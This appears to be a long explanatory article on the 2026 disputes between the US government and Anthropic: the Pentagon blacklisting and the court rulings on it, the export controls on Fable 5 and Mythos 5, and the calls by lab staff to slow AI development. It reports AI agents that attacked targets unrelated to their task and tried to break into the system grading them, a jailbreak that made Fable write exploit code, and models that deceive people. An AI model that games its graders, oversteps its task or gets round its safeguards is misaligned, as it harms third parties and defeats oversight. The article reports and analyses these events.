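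In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and officials told the company that it would have to permit "all lawful uses". In a memo on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered similar wording for every Pentagon AI contract and promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead of "Utopian Idealism".

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

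The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was therefore mostly about who would decide. Michael later told the California court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic was offering a way to relax its limits, but a commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an operation.

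### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's safety-reporting rule, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

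At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

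Civilian agencies complied within days. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using Claude.

The formal paperwork came after Hegseth's announcement. Michael finished a four-page risk memo one working day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

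The negotiations continued. On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable national security threat, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the two laws require

Hegseth made two designations under separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. One was under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, and the other was under section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the legal blog Notice & Comment calls "rarely used".

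| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress passed the original version in a defence bill for 2011 | Congress passed it in 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The risk | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, theft of data or other manipulation of information technology |
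| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Main safeguard | The secretary consults procurement officials and tells Congress which milder measures he considered | The agency gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless there is an urgent national security need |
| Outcome | A California court ruled against the designation in August 2026 | The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September 2026 |

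Neither statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Just Security describes section 3252 as a narrow power to protect the country's most sensitive military systems, and government lawyers later admitted that his broader order had no basis in law.

The lawyers also described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that the designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a Pentagon national security system. The Pentagon could forbid this separately. The omission is odd if officials feared that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its model, because a corrupted model could put flaws into the code it wrote.

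### The California court finds retaliation

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the measures violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech, and that officials had denied the company a fair chance to respond before imposing them. She also found that the designation went beyond what section 3252 allows.

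Some of Lin's best evidence of motive came from Michael's own memo. He wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and had grown further when its leaders questioned a military use of Claude. He also complained that the company was using the talks for "public relations" and acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated these complaints as direct evidence that officials were punishing speech.

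Under a test like the one in Mt. Healthy, the government then had to show that it would have done the same without Anthropic's public criticism. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal would have created the same risk even if the company had kept quiet. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern.

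The government's account of the danger also changed. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone can use it. The government did not rebut this evidence.

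In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael repeated the warning about a shutdown, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War). They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

Lin also found problems with the procedure. Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganisation had given the task to his office. Hegseth did not discuss milder measures, such as ending the contract, in his letters to Congress. Citing the census case, Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext and that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". She left the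 Pentagon free to choose a different supplier by lawful means.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, disagreed. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. This concern is more plausible than secret sabotage, since it does not require anyone at Anthropic to act in bad faith.

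### The appeals court sides with the Pentagon

By law, challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, three of its judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

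The same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. He gave three reasons:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude.
- Those restrictions had stopped tasks for government users on more than one occasion.
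- A dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

Lin had interpreted what seem to be some of the same incidents very differently. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Officials could still have worried about future operations, but the incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would tamper with a model.

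On free speech, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon acted only when the talks failed. He saw the conflict as a contract dispute and Hegseth's insults as "flourishes."

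Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's advocacy was not new and so could not explain the Pentagon's sudden change, and Lin made the same argument about the company's restrictions. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave its final refusal and criticised the Pentagon's demand in the same public statement, so the timing cannot show whether officials were reacting to the refusal or to the criticism.

The rulings also conflict less than they seem to. Lin considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors as well as a designation, and she made the government prove that it would have acted regardless of Anthropic's speech. Katsas reviewed the narrower exclusion under a statute that covers "any person", and he required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. A government could have a lawful reason to remove Claude from its own systems and still punish Anthropic by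 going much further.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. She therefore did not need to decide whether it was retaliation. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas was more concerned that the model was "still unpredictable", whatever the company intended.

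On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

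Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary instead of the threats Congress had described. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling leaves the section 4713 exclusion in place until the full court rehears the case.

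### Was the blacklisting about China?

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when announcing the blacklisting. They spoke of American troops, American lives and elected leaders' right to command the military, all of which would matter against any enemy. In the passages Lin quotes from Michael's memo, "hostile party" refers to Anthropic.

This omission is more informative than usual because section 3252 concerns adversaries. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the original law described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A warning that Chinese agents might tamper with Claude would have fitted the law much better than a complaint about contract terms. If officials received such a warning before they acted, they had a strong legal reason to put it in the file.

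Lin's ruling discusses the government's case in detail but mentions no argument about China. If officials ever raised one, it played little part in their defence of the designation by August. The government filed its entire official record publicly, so secret intelligence is an unlikely explanation for the omission. All the government's evidence for the designation dates from 2 March or later, except a contractor's background report of 26 February, which did not support the alleged risks.

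Competition with China could still have influenced the original demand, which would make it a case of mobilisation. A government that expects to fight a technologically advanced rival has reason to want AI without a supplier's restrictions, and Hegseth applied the demand to every AI contract. But the Pentagon was already using Claude in military operations, and commanders would want a dependable model for those even if China were not a rival.

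Blacklisting Anthropic was a poor way to compete with China. The military had to give up a model that Hegseth had just praised, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Defense Production Act would have suited mobilisation better, because it might have kept Claude available without Anthropic's restrictions. The blacklisting makes sense as mobilisation only if officials expected it to make Anthropic back down or frighten other labs into accepting the Pentagon's terms.

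### Fear, control or punishment?

Several government actions are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months, although finding a replacement may have taken that long. Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a threat. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using the model around that time, while the section 4713 designation was still in force.

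The demand did not fit that fear either, because a company willing to corrupt its model secretly could do so after signing any contract. Government lawyers nearly conceded this when they told Lin that the risk existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Yet Hegseth had threatened the designation specifically to get Anthropic to sign.

Officials had better reason to worry that Claude would refuse a lawful order, or that Anthropic would object to one at a critical moment. That would justify changing suppliers, but it would not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells equipment to the army could not use it to answer customers' emails. The government argued that ordinary procurement rules would not keep Anthropic out of subcontracts, but Lin found that those rules seemed to cover subcontractors and that Michael's memo had not mentioned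 the problem.

A wish to control suppliers better explains why the Pentagon fought over two uses it says it does not intend, and why Hegseth could threaten to treat Anthropic as either essential or dangerous. The two threats are consistent if officials mainly wanted to establish that no company could refuse them, since either one pressed Anthropic to give in. Lin saw them as contradictory, which they are if the danger was sabotage. Michael's email of 4 March also suggests that a deal was still possible on the right terms.

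Retaliation best explains how far the measures went and how officials announced them. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics and announced the punishment before the formal assessment was complete. Control was probably also a motive, because punishing one company publicly warns others not to refuse. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, apparently because they saw a danger beyond Anthropic.

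It is harder to tell whether a lab with better political relations would have been treated the same way. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so there was no similar refusal to compare. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" and wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. He had an obvious interest in that explanation. The memo cannot have provoked the designation, because the press published it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination.

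## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off, because the Commerce Department had forbidden it to give them to any foreigner without a licence. Officials said Anthropic had refused to fix a weakness in Fable, but they also mentioned Chinese access to Mythos, foreign military intelligence and attacks on infrastructure. Critics suspected the administration was punishing a company it disliked.

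Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable 5 refuses many requests about hacking, and Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

### Who could use Mythos before June

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing began in April with 12 partners, all American technology or financial companies. The partners used Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, to find and repair flaws in their own software before hackers could exploit them. Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies after consulting US security agencies. Foreign governments and businesses wanted the same protection, and some weeks before the June launch Anthropic gave officials a list of 111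 more organisations, many of them abroad. The administration approved the list.

The Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic later told the government it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired's sources identified it as SK Telecom, according to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. SK Telecom said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm at the government's request.

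The Post also reported that, before Fable came out, the NSA was urging the administration to impose emergency export controls. If so, the agency's first reason cannot have been the jailbreak, which nobody had found yet. But the NSA had not persuaded the administration by 9 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody objected. Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

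### From launch to shutdown

Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic and has invested at least $13 billion in it. In the days after the launch, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for Fable, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call meant to be about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of frontier models from all labs.

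The following times are US Eastern Time:

- Thursday 11 June: Jassy speaks to Bessent.
- Thursday evening and Friday morning: At least five other companies also call senior officials.
- Early on Friday 12 June: Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to one of them.
- 1 p.m.: The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company.
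- 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- About 10 p.m.: Users lose access to Fable.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company had. Anthropic's sources say the government first described Fable as a threat to national security on Friday and gave no details. If the 1 p.m. call was the first warning, Anthropic had less than four and a half hours before the letter arrived. Officials said Anthropic would not listen. One said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

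Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before it could give either model to a foreign national anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties. It applied to everyone except US citizens and permanent residents, so it covered British customers, Canadian programmers and many of Anthropic's engineers. Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, Americans lost access too.

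### Eighteen days of negotiation

Amodei reportedly spent the weekend trying to persuade officials by phone. By Sunday, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. The same day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. The talks reached an impasse on Tuesday 16 June. Officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no lab knows how to build.

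Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other companies' models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Amodei then took a less active part in the talks, which reduced friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick instead. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick said he had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk of the models reaching the wrong users, and found the safeguards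 appropriate. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export controls.

Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in more than 99% of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon found, but that it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

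Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- assign staff and computing power to joint security research
- work with other labs and the government on a voluntary security standard.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

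The order depended on a doubtful reading of the law. Export law covers sending technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable's weights stay on servers, and users receive only the model's replies. It is unclear whether providing those replies counts as either.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling access to the model a release is "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in 2016 that someone with only potential access to a technology has not necessarily received it. The government's best reply is that a rival could distill the model by training its own on the answers, as Anthropic has often warned that Chinese labs do. But BIS does not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. It is hard to see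 why the possibility of distillation should count for more than the possibility of reverse engineering.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the order more defensible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He argues that the government could clearly control the weights, but that doing so would affect only employees who handle them. The government might also be able to justify controlling particular answers, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use restricted items, such as some hacking tools. But to justify banning all foreign access, officials would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

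Even if access is an export, Lutnick's choice of legal authority was odd. The regulation he cited concerns military intelligence services in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He used it to restrict people from other countries too, including Canadians and Koreans, and did not explain what a military intelligence service could do with the models. He also relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The House members asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that the act requires.

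The only known court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers, employs Canadian programmers in Canada who could no longer use Fable. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which removed Legion's main complaint, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether access is an export. BIS avoided the same question in its November rule on rented chips by regulating the hardware instead.

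### Five explanations

Officials' explanations changed with the speaker and the date.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence services might use the models | Lutnick, in his letter of 12 June | It already barred users in China |
| Anthropic refused to fix a jailbreak or withdraw Fable | David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, on 13 June | A source close to the company says it never refused to fix anything |
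| A group linked to China had gained access to Mythos | An anonymous source, to Semafor, by 13 June | The White House did not raise this in talks about the jailbreak and the controls |
| Anthropic gave Mythos to a Korean company with suspected Chinese ties | Anonymous sources, to The Washington Post, by 15 June | A source close to the company says it cut off a telecommunications firm when asked |
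| Hackers might attack infrastructure in the United States or allied countries | Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, on 16 July | Fable gave attackers no unique abilities |

Several of these could be true together. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that the Semafor and Post stories may describe the same event. If so, the only Chinese connection was a telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access, which is much less alarming than a theft by Chinese spies.

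### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). His account fits the timing well, since officials had let the launch go ahead but acted the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

Anthropic does not deny that the jailbreak worked, but it says the result was harmless. It designs its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who gets slightly past them cannot do much damage. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in the mildest of these three categories and says nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable, despite thousands of hours of prelaunch testing by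 the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and reports that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable had found. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities.

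If a Chinese model could produce everything Amazon got out of Fable, keeping those results from Chinese users would have protected nothing. That weakens the idea that officials acted to deny China a new ability. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was also hard to sustain because similar abilities were available elsewhere.

Officials, however, told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" operable. If they were right, the results in Amazon's report were only a sample. Kimi's success with them would then be little evidence of what else a Chinese intelligence service might get from Fable, because a weaker model can match a stronger one on easy problems and still fail on hard ones.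 Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model.

The main question is therefore whether the jailbreak gave access to those harder abilities, and the public evidence suggests it did not. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions people defending software normally ask. Officials have not published evidence for the stronger claim, and the reports from the five other companies are not public either.

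Anthropic is not a neutral source. It had filed to go public, was valued at $965 billion, and stood to lose a great deal if investors thought the government might recall its products. Its first statement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention that Fable had written code to exploit one of them. The company disclosed this 18 days later.

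The settlement still fits a safety or security motive better than most other explanations. Officials complained about a particular technique, Anthropic built a fix for it, and Lutnick lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, officials had less reason to force Fable off the market. But they may not have had CAISI's assessment when they acted, since the letter arrived only a day after Jassy's call.

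It is harder to explain why the order applied only to foreigners. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital could not. But at 1 p.m. officials had asked Anthropic to take both models down for everyone, and the shutdown gave them roughly that. They could impose a licence requirement within hours but had no quick way to order a recall, which may be why they chose a rule about foreigners, even if foreign users were not their only concern.

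### Was China the reason?

The letter is the only official document that connects the controls with China, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The regulation he used applies only to that kind of risk, so he would have had to mention foreign military intelligence whatever the real worry was.

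Semafor's source gives more direct support for the China explanation. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the White House acted "partly" because it suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos, and notes that China might also try to distil the model. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised China in the talks over Fable, but officials may have kept quiet to protect their intelligence. Secrecy is a poor explanation if the group was SK Telecom, however, because the government had reportedly already asked Anthropic to remove a telecommunications company.

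That removal also makes the June order less useful as a response, because the Korean company had already lost access by 12 June. Controls on Mythos might still have prevented a similar mistake, but officials could have demanded a veto over new Glasswing members without restricting Fable, a different product with stronger safeguards.

The order's scope also suggests that China was not the main concern. Anthropic already blocked access from China. A measure to strengthen that block might have required identity checs or banned companies with Chinese owners. Lutnick instead cut off allies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. The promises Anthropic published when the controls ended don't mention checking users' nationality. Lutnick's partial release of Mythos 5 also covered the foreign employees of approved organisations, and the wording Axios quoted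 makes no exception for Chinese citizens.

The order of the releases suggests that officials cared who had the models. They let vetted organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, four days before they let the public use Fable 5. That fits a fear that hostile users, who could include Chinese intelligence, Russian intelligence or criminals, would gain access through a service open to the public.

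Helberg had more reason than most officials to cite China when explaining the controls. He had supported the proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, and he now leads Pax Silica, an international effort to keep China out of AI supply chains. But he told Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*, that the aim was to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries. China could carry out such attacks, so his answer does not rule out concern about China. He also spoke two weeks after the dispute ended, when he had good reason to make the order sound considerate towards allies who had lost access.

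Suspicion of China probably made officials less willing to trust Anthropic when Amazon's report arrived. Wired's sources also said that worries about SK Telecom compounded those about the jailbreak. The Post reported that the NSA wanted controls before anyone found a jailbreak, which would give China a larger role. That account also makes Amazon's tip look less important, and Gizmodo notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. Wired's report makes it unlikely that the Korean connection was invented, but Wired and the Post may have spoken to the same officials.

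The government would probably not have acted on 12 June without Amazon's report, because worries about SK Telecom had not stopped the launch three days earlier. But if officials had not already been worried about SK Telecom, they might have given Anthropic a few days to build a fix.

### Was it retaliation?

The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic that year, and the Northern District of California later ruled that the blacklisting was meant to punish the company's speech. Hegseth welcomed the new controls as proof that the Pentagon was right when it "kicked" Anthropic out "forever". Sacks, who had called the company "woke" before the Pentagon dispute began, insisted that the two episodes were unrelated and that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities.

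No other lab received such a letter. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* argues that the government singled out Anthropic "through ignorance or malice" over a weakness that other leading models share. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat to national security because none reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration. If the official was right, no other lab had an equally dangerous model. But Jassy had warned Bessent about every lab's models, so the government had at least been told that the problem extended beyond Anthropic.

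OpenAI is a better comparison, because by 26 June it had agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model at first to partners that officials had approved. OpenAI had much better relations with the administration, so personal hostility cannot fully explain the pressure on Anthropic. Still, the government treated OpenAI more gently. It made its request before OpenAI's launch, but threatened Anthropic with prosecution three days after Anthropic's launch. OpenAI also complied, having already seen what could happen to a lab that did not.

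The way the dispute ended also counts against the idea that the controls were simply revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Lutnick lifted them after 18 days, even though Anthropic had not dropped its lawsuits or given up its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Officials who wanted to hurt the company as much as possible could have refused the fix or waited longer, especially with its share sale approaching.

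Anger at Anthropic's behaviour in June is a more plausible explanation. Officials complained of "recklessness" and a "lack of seriousness". One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem. That complaint could be about safety, because a company that plays down warnings is more dangerous than one that acts on them. It could also be about obedience. According to Fox Business' sources, the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the June order on reviewing new models, which was supposed to be voluntary.

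The terms of the settlement are consistent with the government wanting control as well as safety. Fixing one jailbreak did not require Anthropic to give the government earlier access to future models or to set up teams to work on the government's priorities. Anthropic had its own reasons to offer these commitments, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years and wanted common rules for all labs. But it is no longer entirely free to withdraw them, because Lutnick's letter ending the controls said he could restore the controls "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

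## Calls to slow AI development, and the answer that China would win

Four weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the government to help create ways to slow AI development. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a slowdown. Trump refused, saying the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead. Here competition with China was a reason to leave the labs alone, but a month later a Pentagon official threatened them with export controls if they did not cooperate with the government.

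### What the labs asked for

The employees published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools needed to slow development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

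The signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Among them were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories argued that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The mathematical model of an AI race centres on the same problem, since each team takes more risks for fear that a rival will win.

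In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown. His first reason was that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of new AI, had been under way since about the summer. His second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

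His plan had three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei did not propose to halt training. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model would behave. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use extra time to study those faults directly.

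Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step needed government help, because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver and that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed the risks as overblown (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

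### "Whoever wins AI wins"

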